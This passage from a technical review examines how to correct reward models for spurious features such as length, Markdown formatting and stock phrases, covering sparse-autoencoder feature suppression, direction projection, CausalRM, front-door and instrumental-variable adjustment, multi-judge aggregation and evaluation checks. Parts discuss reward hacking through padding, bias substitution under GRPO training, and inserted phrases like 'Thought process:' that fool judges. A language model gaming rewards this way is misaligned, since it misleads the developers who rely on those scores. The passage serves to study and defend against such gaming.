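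The edit looked more useful when the reward models were used to choose training data for language models. Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, rose from 37.5% to 41.9% with GRM and from 37.8% to 39.5% with FsfairX. Shinoda and colleagues report no separate results for reasoning.

### Choosing features with matched pairs

An experiment is a better basis than correlation for deciding what to edit. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text, and then write a plain version of each with the same words. The questions came equally from chat, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Only the markup differs within a pair, so any difference in activations comes from the formatting.

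To find the features, they used sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Llama-3.1-8B, the language model underlying the six reward models in the main test. Each autoencoder has 131,072 features. For every feature, Sun and colleagues calculate the average difference in activation between the two versions (its strength) and how much that difference varies across pairs. They rescale both to run from 0 to 1 and compute

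score = strength / (variation + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The method sets the ten highest-scoring features from the first ten layers to zero and passes the reconstructed activation on.

The size of ε can change which features score highest. Suppose one feature has a strength of 0.8 and a variation of 0.4, while another has a strength of 0.05 and a variation of 0.001. With ε = 0.1, the strong feature scores higher (1.6 against 0.5), but with ε = 0.01 the weak one does (4.5 against 2.0). The rule seems to have worked for Sun and colleagues, because their published examples respond to bold markers, lists and headings. But one of them responds to headings and code blocks in software documentation, so deleting it may also remove information about content.

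The main test was RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers in different styles. These are averages over the six reward models:

| Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: correct answer has the better format | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Normal: same format | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Hard: incorrect answer has the better format | 46.2% | 53.5% |

A reward model that ignored style would be equally accurate in all three rows. SteerRM raised accuracy on the hard comparisons by 7.3 points, but it closed less than a third of the gap between easy and hard. Length probably accounts for some of the remaining gap. In Shinoda and colleagues' tests, local regression, which corrects only for length, reversed FsfairX's bias, raising its accuracy on the hard comparisons from 49.8% to 80.1% and lowering it on the easy ones from 88.4% to 59.6%.

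On RM-Bench's mathematics questions, average accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, and nearly all of the gain came from one model, Skywork-Reward, which scores whole responses, unlike the Skywork PRM discussed earlier. Sun and colleagues ran a more direct test on 200 pairs of mathematics and programming answers. Skywork-Reward ranked 131 pairs correctly. After they added phrases such as "glad to help" to the incorrect answers, it ranked 122 correctly. Suppressing politeness features raised its score on the altered pairs to 132. This is encouraging for reducing the effect of stock phrases on reasoning scores, but they tested only one model and did not report the corrected model's accuracy on the unaltered pairs.

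SteerRM has the same reconstruction problem as CRA. Passing an activation through the autoencoder without deleting anything changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 on average, depending on the layer. The main results combine this change with the effect of deletion, and the fix suggested for CRA would separate the two.

The method also needs a fair number of pairs. With 50 pairs, only three of the ten selected features matched those chosen with 500, and Skywork-Reward's overall accuracy fell by 3.9 points. The gain on hard comparisons was 1.4 points with 100 pairs and 9.2 with 500, although Sun and colleagues consider 100 pairs comparable to 500.

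The features also transfer poorly between reward models. Features chosen on Skywork-Reward lowered overall accuracy on the other five models by an average of 3.1 points, whereas features chosen for each model raised it by 0.3. For the Tulu model, accuracy on the easy comparisons fell from 91.9% to 54.2%.

### Projecting out a direction

Sun and colleagues also tried a correction without an autoencoder, subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain activations from every activation. Overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%, and they concluded that effective correction requires sparse features. But the subtraction shifts the activations of plain and formatted answers by the same amount, even though plain answers have no formatting to remove.

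A projection removes only as much of a direction as each activation contains. To correct for length, *One Bias After Another* takes the average final-layer activation for verbose correct solutions to GSM8K problems, subtracts the average for concise correct ones, and scales the result to a vector p of length 1. The edited activation is

h − α(p·h)p,

where α sets the strength and is 1 for length. In many reward models the score is a linear function of this activation, w·h, so the corrected score is

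w·h − α(w·p)(p·h).

This is a length penalty that uses the model's internal measure of length, p·h, instead of the token count. The coefficient w·p comes from the model, so the correction can also favour length if the model penalises it. Because this score is additive, projection with α = 1 ranks all candidates in the same order as backdoor averaging over p·h.

Both require p to contain no information about correctness. The language model that wrote the verbose solutions was told to add explanation, so p may partly encode how well a solution is explained.

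The next table shows how often each reward model preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one, before and after the projection:

| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution verbose |
|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
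| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |

The first three improved greatly on verbose solutions and lost almost nothing on concise ones. The projection left DeBERTa slightly below chance, so its 83.7% evidently came from length.

The same direction had a different effect on RewardBench2, which covers chat, safety and reasoning. DeBERTa's correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07, while AllenAI-Llama-8B's rose from 0.37 to 0.44 and the other three models' rose by 0.01 to 0.04. *One Bias After Another* treats these increases as the intended correction, since the four models penalise verbose GSM8K solutions. But longer responses already scored higher on RewardBench2, so favouring length strengthens that pattern. Whether this is a mistake depends on how quality varies with length on RewardBench2, which the correlation does not measure.

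Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. This result passed the paper's statistical test for no meaningful loss, but so would a true loss of almost 5 points, which is about the spread among the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

Best-of-64 selection on GSM8K is closer to how developers use a PRM. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, almost entirely because DeBERTa gained 3.6 points. The other four models, whose scores had hardly depended on length within a question before the correction, changed by 0.2 points or less. Huang and colleagues' local regression, fitted across all questions, lowered average accuracy to 61.2% and slightly strengthened the correlation between score and length within questions. This supports the earlier advice to remove differences between problems before fitting a length curve.

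Some features do not lie along one removable direction. After the length projection, a second classifier could still rank a verbose solution above a concise one 77% of the time from Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's activations. Agreement with the user is even harder to remove. In one test, a wrong suggestion overturned Skywork-Qwen-8B's correct choice 36.5% of the time, and projection reduced this to 16.0%. But the share of wrong choices that a right suggestion corrected also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The reward model apparently uses much the same direction for right and wrong suggestions.

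### Separating the factors during training

Every method so far requires someone to name the feature. CausalRM, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, does not. An encoder turns the reward model's final activation into two lists, a "causal" part of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part of 512. Training then combines four aims:

- A reward head, which receives only the causal part, learns to score the preferred response higher.
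- A penalty limits the information in each part.
- A decoder reconstructs the original activation from both parts, which discourages the encoder from discarding information.
- An adversarial head tries to predict the preference from the non-causal part, while the encoder learns to make it fail.

The paper's invariance condition requires the reward to be statistically independent of the non-causal factors. This is stricter than requiring the reward to stay the same when only those factors change. Even a perfect PRM would fail the paper's condition in the first worked example, where polished steps are valid more often than unpolished ones.

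A more serious weakness of the adversarial term is that it drives whatever predicts the label out of the non-causal part, which the reward head never receives. If annotators favour polish, polish predicts the label, so training pushes the encoder to remove it from the non-causal part. The decoder still needs that information, which may then end up in the causal part, where the reward head can use it. The information penalty discourages this, but it also discourages keeping information about validity. The training objective therefore separates features that predict the labels from those that do not, and harmful spurious features are among those that do.

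The experimental results are better than this argument suggests. In one experiment, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred chat responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. A standard reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7. Removing the adversarial term lowered CausalRM's accuracy by 3.3 points, so the term helps, even if the paper's explanation for it is incomplete.

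For mathematics, the training data paired correct with incorrect solutions, and both reward models started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Measure | Standard | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution preferred, GSM8K | 75.5% | 81.7% |
| Correct solution preferred, MATH | 60.2% | 58.4% |
| Correct solution preferred, five new problem sets | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| Problems solved after PPO, GSM8K | 85.5% | 91.8% |
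| Problems solved after PPO, MATH | 50.1% | 56.1% |
| Problems solved after PPO, five new problem sets | 83.1% | 89.6% |

The language model solved 53.3% of the MATH problems before PPO, so training with the standard reward model lowered its accuracy and training with CausalRM raised it. CausalRM's lead over the best competing method was much smaller, at 0.5 points on MATH and 1.1 on the new problem sets. A third method fell to 24.9% on MATH, largely because its solutions often left out the boxed final answer, so some differences in this test may reflect format as well as reasoning.

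To measure sensitivity to length, the researchers grouped the preferred solutions by length and took the standard deviation of the groups' average rewards. It was 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.13 without the adversarial term. Two methods designed specifically to remove length bias scored 0.12 and 0.09. Using only preferred solutions is sensible because differences in correctness then can't cause the variation between groups. But the solutions answer different problems, and a reward model could reasonably be less certain about long solutions to hard problems.

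The labels record which solution is correct overall, so the causal part can contain anything that predicts this. In a supporting test, changing the boxed answer changed CausalRM's reward more than the other models' rewards. This sensitivity is useful for choosing a final answer, but it is not evidence that the model can detect an invalid step. The paper leaves process reward models (PRMs) to future work.

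### When the language model adapts to the correction

A correction that works on a fixed set of responses can still fail when a language model trains against it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. Responses became shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change.

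A calculation shows how this can happen. Training usually penalizes moving away from the starting model, with weight β. If the features are jointly normal and the rest of the reward is unrelated to them, the optimal trained model shifts their averages by Σg/β, where g lists the reward's coefficients on the features and Σ is the features' covariance matrix. Suppose length and confident phrasing each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is −0.5 because confident assertions replace explanations. The reward has a coefficient of 1 on length and 0.4 on confidence, and β is 1.

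| Reward | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Length coefficient removed | −0.2 | +0.4 |

The coefficient on confidence is the same in both rows. In the original reward, the preference for length had masked it.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from this kind of substitution or from overcorrection, even if the true reward of every response in the set is known. They examined 30 published works on correcting reward models or preference training and found that none reported the evidence needed to distinguish these outcomes. Shinoda and colleagues' results include a small example of substitution. When GRM was used to choose the training data for Gemma-2, adding a fixed length penalty shortened the responses but raised the average number of exclamation marks from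 0.50 to 0.66.

### Choosing between suppression and backdoor adjustment

| Method | Data needed | Cost | Correct signal at risk | Behaviour on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron medians | Measured features, plus preference labels for the search | 100 search trials, no retraining | Content that correlates with the feature | Very small gains; length bias in FsfairX unchanged |
| SteerRM | About 500 matched pairs and a suitable autoencoder | An autoencoder pass in each edited layer, no retraining | Content that shares a feature with formatting | Features transfer poorly to other reward models |
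| Projection | Matched long and short solutions | One vector operation per score, no retraining | Anything else along the direction | Length correlation fell for one model and rose for four |
| CausalRM | Preference labels only | Full training, 6.5 hours against 6.2 for a standard model | Unclear, but accuracy on MATH fell by 1.8 points | Higher average accuracy on five new problem sets |

Projection is better than averaging when the score is linear in the final activation and the feature lies along one direction in that activation, because it gives the same ranking with only one run of the model and no prior. The developer should find the direction using the kind of text that the reward model will score, given the results on RewardBench2.

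Earlier layers are different because later computation can combine the feature with the rest of the step. At these layers, SteerRM's single pass is enough for rare features, but for common ones CRA's averaging may be worth the extra passes. SteerRM's matched pairs would still be better than CRA's t-test for choosing the features, because they hold the wording and correctness of the answer fixed. For a PRM, these should be pairs of single steps, with activations read at the token where the PRM gives its score.

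The case for neuron medians is weaker. They don't require an autoencoder or matched pairs, but simpler corrections worked better for length on FsfairX, and there is little evidence for other features. CausalRM suits a developer who already plans to train a reward model, has labels for whole solutions and does not know which features cause the problem.

Backdoor adjustment is still the better choice when the confounder is recorded but is not a property of the text, such as which annotator labelled a step or whether they knew the final answer. The reward model never receives this information, so its activations may contain no feature to suppress. The developer can instead apply the adjustment formula to the labels before training, provided that both valid and invalid steps occur for each value of the confounder.

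## Adjusting for confounders that were not recorded

Backdoor adjustment requires a value of the confounder for every label, but often nobody recorded these values. Several methods from causal inference work without them, though each requires assumptions about what the hidden confounder influences.

### When the person who asks also judges

In many preference datasets, the person who asks a question also chooses between two answers to it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use medical experts as an example of how this can confound the labels. Experts ask about niche topics, so the answers they see contain more jargon, and they also tend to prefer detailed answers. Expertise therefore influences both which texts people judge and how they judge them.

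Suppose experts make up 20% of users but supply 80% of the comparisons on a niche topic. They prefer the more technical answer 90% of the time, while other users prefer it 30% of the time. The technical answer then wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the recorded comparisons. If all users had judged them, it would have won 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42%. Under the standard model of comparisons, the difference in reward is the log-odds of the win rate, so it changes from +1.27 to −0.32 and the ranking reverses.

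If the dataset records expertise (C), the target becomes E[L(x; a, b) | C = c], the average label within one group. Unconfoundedness then only has to hold among people with the same C. But positivity is harder to satisfy, because each group must have some chance of seeing every combination of prompt and answers. For reasoning, the experts' average may also be more useful than everyone's, since experts can better check a technical proof.

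Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with chat comparisons from the HH-RLHF dataset. Each user had one of two objectives, helpfulness or harmlessness, and each prompt came from the part of the dataset written for one of them. Synthetic labels marked the better answer under each objective, including for prompts written for the other. The researchers used six training sets with different values of ρ, the probability that a prompt matched the user's objective. Prompt and objective were unrelated at ρ = 0.5 and always matched at ρ = 1.

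At ρ = 1, all three reward models tested were accurate on matched prompts but scored just below 55% on mismatched ones, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on mismatched prompts improved as ρ fell. A model with a shared representation of the text and a separate output for each objective did better than one that received the objective as an input. Training the shared representation so that it could not predict the objective helped further, especially when confounding was strong.

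All three models used the objective during training, but real datasets seldom record it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users to explain their choices, or inferring their objectives from background information. Randomly assigning prompts to users would remove the confounding, although users' tastes would still differ. PRM800K's labellers did not write the problems they judged, so this kind of confounding mainly concerns reward models trained on users' feedback.

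### Front-door adjustment

Pearl also introduced a criterion that allows for a hidden common cause of X and Y. It uses a mediator M, which must meet three conditions:

1. X affects Y only through M.
2. No backdoor path between X and M is open.
3. X blocks every backdoor path between M and Y.

The effect is then given by the front-door formula, which *An expanded version of the front door criterion* (2024) states as

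P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) Σₓ′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′).

The formula combines the effect of X on M with the effect of M on Y. Condition 2 ensures that P(m | x) is the effect of X on M. The inner sum gives the effect of M on Y through a backdoor adjustment for X. Every combination of x and m must be possible.

Suppose annotators first record whether they found an error in a step (M) and then accept or reject the step (Y). Polish is the hidden confounder. Half the steps are valid, and 80% of valid steps are polished, compared with 20% of invalid ones. Annotators find no error in 90% of valid steps and 30% of invalid ones, regardless of polish. They accept a step with probability 0.2, plus 0.5 if they found no error and another 0.3 if the step is polished.

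The acceptance rates are 0.89 for valid steps and 0.41 for invalid ones, a difference of 0.48. The front-door formula gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, which is the true effect, even though nobody recorded polish.

But polish may also hide errors. Suppose the chance of finding no error is 0.15, plus 0.6 if the step is valid and 0.2 if it is polished. The true effect is still 0.30, but the front-door formula now gives 0.42, which removes only half the bias in the raw difference of 0.54. Condition 3 can also fail if stricter annotators both find more errors and accept fewer steps. Conditioning on the annotator would fix that, if the dataset identifies who annotated each step.

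Other variables between the reasoning and its label are less suitable:

- The text of the step carries all of validity's effect if annotators see nothing else. But the writer influences both the text and its validity, which violates condition 2. Each text is also either valid or invalid, so the formula requires combinations that cannot occur.
- The solution's final answer fails condition 1 if annotators also read the step. It fails condition 2 because difficulty influences both validity and the final answer, unless the analyst holds the problem fixed.
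- The results of the continuations completely determine a completion label, so they meet condition 1. But the formula then simply returns P(y | x), the uncorrected rate.
- A program's check of the step may depend little on style, but annotators who read the step themselves violate condition 1. If the check did depend only on validity, it would probably be a better training label than the annotator's decision.

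*An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) notes that researchers have rarely used the front-door criterion, probably because its conditions are hard to meet. These conditions can be relaxed so that they need to hold only among cases with the same observed variables, such as the same problem. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) gives broader conditions under which the formula is valid. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) studies mediators that are themselves affected by a hidden confounder, as the annotators' error reports are when polish hides mistakes.

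### Instrumental variables

An instrument is a variable Z that changes the cause D, affects the outcome Y only through D, and has no common cause with Y. In a linear model, the effect of D on Y is

Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, D).

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests using randomly assigned response templates as an instrument to estimate how a response's quality affects human preference. The templates would set the format independently of the content. The estimate divides a template's effect on preference by its effect on quality, but a template that doesn't change the content barely changes the quality, so the denominator is close to zero. People may also like or dislike the format itself. If a template raised the share of valid steps by only 0.05 and raised acceptance by 0.02 through its appearance alone, the estimated effect of validity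 would be too high by 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.40.

Randomly inserted errors would make a better instrument. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program edits a valid step, the edit makes the step invalid 80% of the time, and the acceptance rate is 0.24 lower for edited steps. The effect of validity is then 0.24 / 0.80 = 0.30, if the edit doesn't affect style. A developer can use this to measure how strongly the labels respond to validity, but not to score a new step.

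### Inferring confounders from several judges

If several language models score the same answers, the pattern of their agreement may reveal a bias they share. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to combine the scores of 11 to 20 model judges, each with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It assumes that a hidden quality Q and one or more hidden confounders influence the scores, and that some judges are also directly related to each other.

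CARE-SVD, the version for continuous scores, starts from the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix. If all the variables are jointly normal, this inverse equals S − L. S contains the direct links between judges and is mostly zeros. L contains the links that arise from the hidden variables, and its rank is at most the number of those variables. CARE-SVD estimates S and L, takes the leading eigenvector of L as the direction of quality, and uses it to weight the judges.

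Agreement between judges is not enough to identify the hidden variables. Suppose one judge's score is 0.8 × quality + 0.6 × style, another's is 0.6 × quality + 0.8 × style, and quality and style are independent with variance 1. Both scores have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.96. The variances and covariance would be the same if the first score were quality alone and the second were 0.96 × quality + 0.28 × style.

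To rule out such alternatives, Zhao and colleagues assume that the hidden variables are independent and differ in strength, and that the judges' links to them are orthogonal. Orthogonality means that the products of each judge's link to quality and its link to a confounder add up to zero. This holds, for example, if each judge responds to only one hidden variable. It fails if every judge rewards both validity and polish, because all the products are then positive. Zhao and colleagues prove that small violations cause small errors, but a preference for polish that all judges share may not be a small violation.

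Even when these conditions hold, the mathematics doesn't show which factor is quality. CARE-SVD assumes that quality is the strongest factor. In a simulation where most of the judges' scores depended only on the confounder, CARE-SVD's accuracy fell towards chance as the confounder grew stronger.

A second version, CARE-Tensor, handles binary quality and a binary confounder. It divides the judges into three groups whose scores must be independent of one another once both hidden variables are fixed, and uses the averages of products of three scores, one from each group. It stayed accurate in the same simulation, but Zhao and colleagues gave it the correct groups and used a small labelled sample to identify quality.

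The table shows the mean absolute error on six scoring datasets. The best baseline is the one with the lowest error among majority vote, averaging and two methods that model the judges' reliability without confounders.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Average | Best baseline | CARE-SVD | Reduction from best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET (0–100 scale) | 31.153 | 33.663 | 29.073 | 27.629 | 5.0% |
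| FeedbackQA | 0.822 | 0.830 | 0.793 | 0.730 | 7.9% |
| Review-5K | 2.608 | 2.274 | 2.274 | 1.957 | 13.9% |
| Summarize | 1.417 | 1.394 | 1.362 | 1.325 | 2.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 0.851 | 0.686 | 0.680 | 0.623 | 8.4% |
| Yelp | 0.923 | 1.037 | 0.923 | 0.694 | 24.8% |

CARE-SVD had the lowest error on every dataset. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 26.8%, compares it with majority vote on UltraFeedback. The reduction there is 9.2% compared with plain averaging. The paper also reports average reductions of 17.37% against averaging and 12.75% against majority vote. These match the change in the summed errors, so they depend almost entirely on ASSET, which has a scale of 0 to 100. Averaging the six percentage reductions instead gives 15.2% against averaging and 17.6% against majority vote.

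CARE-Tensor beat every baseline on five of six classification and preference datasets. CARE-SVD did so on only two and had the lowest accuracy of all the methods on one. Zhao and colleagues chose the settings for both versions using 15% of the data as a validation set, so the results depended partly on labels, even though the method itself does not need them.

To interpret the hidden factors, Zhao and colleagues correlated them with measurable features of the text. On Review-5K, a set of peer reviews, one factor had a correlation of 0.49 with length and about −0.4 with both sentence length and reading difficulty. Another had a correlation of −0.46 with length and nearly 0.3 with the other two features. The paper describes these patterns as opposite, but an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary. Reversing the second factor's sign makes the patterns alike, so they may not be separate biases. On PKU-Safer,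 a dataset of safety preferences, CARE-Tensor's confounder had a correlation of only 0.12 with length.

Zhao and colleagues got better evidence from a controlled test in which they added two simple programs to the judges, one of which scored answers by their length. That program had a weight of 0.74 on the second factor and 0.10 on the quality factor. Two human judges had weights of about 0.34 on quality and less than 0.1 on the second factor. CARE-SVD can therefore isolate a length bias when one judge has it strongly and most others don't.

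None of the twelve datasets tests step-by-step reasoning. The closest test used wrong answers designed to fool the judges, such as the phrase "Thought process:" on its own. Majority vote accepted this phrase 67.4% of the time, and CARE-Tensor never did. But every answer in this test was wrong, so a method that rejected everything would have received a perfect score.

### When a substitute confounder absorbs the wrong variables

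A developer might want to use one of CARE's factors as Z in the adjustment formula. Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019), in *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, criticise a similar method, the deconfounder. The deconfounder takes many possible causes of one outcome, infers a variable that makes them independent of each other, and adjusts for that variable as if it were the missing confounder.

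Ogburn and colleagues show that the inferred variable can contain things that should not be held fixed. For example, if one cause affects another, making the two independent can require holding fixed a mediator between them. The inferred variable can also absorb a collider, or part of a mediator that only one cause affects. The observed data cannot rule this out, because they are compatible with both the presence and the absence of hidden confounding. The approach can work if the same hidden structure affects every cause and the outcome, as shared ancestry does in genetic studies.

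The objection doesn't apply directly to CARE's combined scores. The deconfounder infers its variable from causes, while CARE infers hidden variables from their effects, the judges' scores. CARE also estimates quality itself and doesn't adjust a causal effect for the inferred confounders. But the objection does apply if a developer adjusts for one of CARE's inferred factors. For example, valid steps may include more complete justifications, which judges reward. If a "length" factor captures that completeness, adjusting for it would remove part of validity's effect. The factor is also a collider because it is inferred from the judges' scores, which depend on both validity and style.

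### Double machine learning and a built-in zero

Double machine learning estimates the effect of a cause D on an outcome Y when there are many recorded confounders X. One model predicts Y from X and another predicts D from X, each applied to data it was not trained on. Regressing the prediction errors for Y on the prediction errors for D then gives an estimate of the effect. Small mistakes in the two models add little bias because the bias depends on the product of those mistakes.

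In one of Fokoué's simulations, the true effect was 0.5 and the confounder had a non-linear influence. Ordinary regression was off by about 0.31 at every sample size, and double machine learning by less than 0.002. The confounder was recorded, so this result doesn't show how well either method works when a confounder is not recorded.

Another simulation models reward hacking. A hidden variable, user engagement, influences both the quality of a response's content (C) and its length (L). The human preference is Y = 2C + noise, so length has no effect on preference. The reward model's only inputs are L and Ĉ, a noisy measure of content. Ordinary regression of Y on both gives length a weight of about 0.53. Fokoué reports that double machine learning gives length a weight of about zero.

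The weight of 0.53 comes from the noise in Ĉ. If content has variance v, length has variance V, their covariance is s and the noise in Ĉ has variance d, the weight on length is

2ds / [(v + d)V − s²].

The weight on length is zero when d = 0, because length adds no information when content is measured perfectly. With v = V = 1, s = 0.6 and d = 0.5, the weight is 0.6 / 1.14 = 0.53. Fokoué does not list the variances used in the simulation, but these values reproduce the simulation's result.

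The paper obtains the zero by "partialling out" length from Ĉ and Y, which means removing the part of each that length predicts. Regressing what remains of Y on what remains of Ĉ gives a weight for content, which in a linear model equals the weight from ordinary regression. This procedure does not estimate a weight for length. Estimating one would require removing from Y and L what Ĉ predicts and regressing what remains of Y on what remains of L, which gives 0.53. The paper plots estimated length weights only for ordinary regression. It notes that length's true effect on preference is zero "by construction", but this describes the simulated data, not the reward model. The reward model's zero also seems to be built in, because the procedure leaves the model without a length term.

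In this simulation, leaving out the length term stops a language model from gaining reward by padding, but a developer could leave it out without double machine learning. This would also not be enough for a PRM, because its measure of content comes from the text and may change with length. If engagement is recorded, the effect of length can actually be estimated as zero, because length and preference are unrelated once engagement is held fixed.

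### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

When none of these methods is convincing, a developer can still use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to reverse a ranking. In the earlier CRA example, a sound step had an adjusted score of 0.75 and a wrong step had 0.66. Suppose these scores estimate how often annotators accept similar steps, and that some annotators knew the final answer but nobody recorded which ones.

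Let δ be the amount by which knowing the answer raises an annotator's acceptance rate. Let γ be the share of labels that come from annotators who know the answer among steps like the sound one, minus that share among steps like the wrong one. If δ is the same for both kinds of step, the backdoor formula reduces the gap between the scores by δγ, so the ranking reverses if δγ is greater than 0.75 − 0.66 = 0.09.

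| Effect on acceptance (δ) | Difference in shares needed to reverse the ranking (γ) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | more than 0.90 |
| 0.2 | more than 0.45 |
| 0.3 | more than 0.30 |
| 0.5 | more than 0.18 |

Comparing these values with a recorded confounder shows whether they are plausible. In the first worked example, polish raised acceptance by 0.50 on average, and the share of polished steps differed by 0.60 between valid and invalid steps. The product, 0.30, is the amount that adjustment removed. A hidden confounder less than a third as strong could reverse the ranking of 0.75 and 0.66.

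If knowing the answer affects the two kinds of step differently, the gap shrinks by

δ₁(p₁ − p) − δ₂(p₂ − p),

where 1 refers to the sound step, 2 to the wrong step, and p₁, p₂ and p are the shares of labels from annotators who knew the answer, for steps like each of the two and for all steps. Equal shares are then not enough to protect the ranking. If p₁ and p₂ are both 0.9, p is 0.5, δ₁ is 0.4 and δ₂ is 0.1, the gap shrinks by 0.12 and the ranking reverses. Assigning annotators to steps at random makes all three shares equal on average, so this confounder cannot systematically favour either step, however large its effect on acceptance.

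## Checking an adjusted score before relying on it

After an adjustment, a reward model's score can be more accurate and less correlated with length but still be confounded. Developers usually report these two improvements, but neither shows that the adjustment worked. Accuracy can also fall when an adjustment does remove the confounding.

In the first worked example, 80% of valid steps were polished, compared with 20% of invalid ones. A score that detected only polish would rank a random valid step above a random invalid one 64% of the time, below it 4% of the time, and tie them the remaining 32%. If coin tosses settled the ties, the score would be right 80% of the time. An adjustment that completely removed the influence of polish would leave every pair tied, and accuracy would fall to 50%.

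Accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to confounding. For instance, CRA averages several scores for each step, which may cancel some random error. Best-of-N accuracy also counts only final answers, so a method gets full credit for selecting a solution that reaches the right answer through invalid steps.

A lower correlation with length is even weaker evidence, because random scores do not correlate with length either. The projection method in *One Bias After Another* cut the average strength of this correlation from 0.076 to 0.007 among solutions to the same GSM8K problem, but best-of-64 accuracy rose by only 0.7 points. The correlation can also mislead when measured across different prompts. Lamparth and colleagues applied Huang and colleagues' length calibration to five reward models and tested them on AlpacaEval. The average strength of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across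 all prompts. However, best-of-N selection compares responses to the same prompt, and among those, four of the five models ended up favouring shorter responses, three of them with a stronger correlation than before.

The checks below start with fixed solutions and leave training, the most expensive test, until last.

### Separation within each level of the feature

The first check is to group steps by the feature and measure how often a valid step outscores an invalid one in the same group. The table below shows how often the valid step scores higher in invented data with equal numbers of valid long, invalid long, valid short and invalid short steps, so the four kinds of pair are equally common.

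| Pair | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Both long | 80% | 70% |
| Both short | 80% | 80% |
| Valid long, invalid short | 99% | 75% |
| Valid short, invalid long | 28% | 75% |
| All pairs | 72% | 75% |

The adjustment removed a large bonus for length, which fixed most of the errors in the fourth row and raised overall accuracy. But it also made valid and invalid long steps harder to tell apart. On a hard problem where every candidate step is long, selecting steps by the adjusted score would give worse results than using the original.

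SteerRM is a mild case of this. It raised average accuracy on RM-Bench slightly but lowered it when the two answers had the same format.

The check should also compare solutions to the same problem. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a critic, a model that predicts during training whether a solution will reach the right answer. Given only the first 256 tokens of each solution, the critic scored a successful solution above a failed one 95.8% of the time when the two could come from different problems. When both solutions were to the same problem, the figure fell to 52.6%, barely better than chance, which shows that the critic had mostly been separating easy problems from hard ones.

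Unfinished solutions can inflate the result in a similar way. With complete texts, the critic ranked pairs of solutions to the same problem correctly 83.7% of the time, but only 74.6% of the time when both solutions had finished within the token limit. Solutions that run out of tokens are rarely correct, so they are easy to rank below finished ones.

An adjusted score passes if separation between steps or solutions from the same problem holds steady or improves at every level of the feature. It fails if separation drops at any level that matters in use, regardless of the overall figure. The sample has to be fairly large. Li and colleagues had more than 300 usable problems with 32 solutions each, and their 95% intervals still extended about two points either way. A test of that size would easily detect the ten-point fall in the table but could miss a one-point fall.

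### Controls for the edit itself

Methods that edit activations need two controls. For the first, the developer repeats the whole procedure with sets of random features that are about as active as the selected ones, and measures final accuracy each time. If the selected features were no better than random ones, they would beat all of 20 random sets only about 5% of the time. If several random sets do as well as the selected features, the gain comes from disturbing or averaging the scores, not from the particular features chosen.

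A developer can test a length correction, which has no features to randomise, by shuffling the recorded lengths among the steps and retraining the correction. Any gain that remains after the shuffle cannot come from length.

For the second control, the developer passes each activation through the sparse autoencoder without changing any feature. Suppose accuracy is 57% with the original activations, 59% with the unedited reconstruction and 60% with the edit. The total gain is three points, but the edit contributes only one. The method passes if accuracy stays about the same after reconstruction and rises after the edit. If the reconstruction lowers accuracy and the edit only restores it, the developer should add just the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions to the original activation, as suggested for CRA.

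### Locating the first error

The next check tests whether the score responds to invalid steps, which best-of-N accuracy cannot show. It uses solutions in which people have marked the first error, such as those in ProcessBench. Labels made from completions are unsuitable because they can have the same faults as the PRM.

The developer should choose the threshold for calling a step wrong separately for the original and adjusted scores, using solutions outside the test set, because an adjustment usually shifts the scores. Suppose a PRM finds the first error in 40% of flawed solutions and passes 90% of correct ones. Its ProcessBench F1, the harmonic mean of the two shares, is 55.4. If a stricter threshold changes the shares to 60% and 70%, F1 rises to 64.6 even though the PRM's scores are the same.

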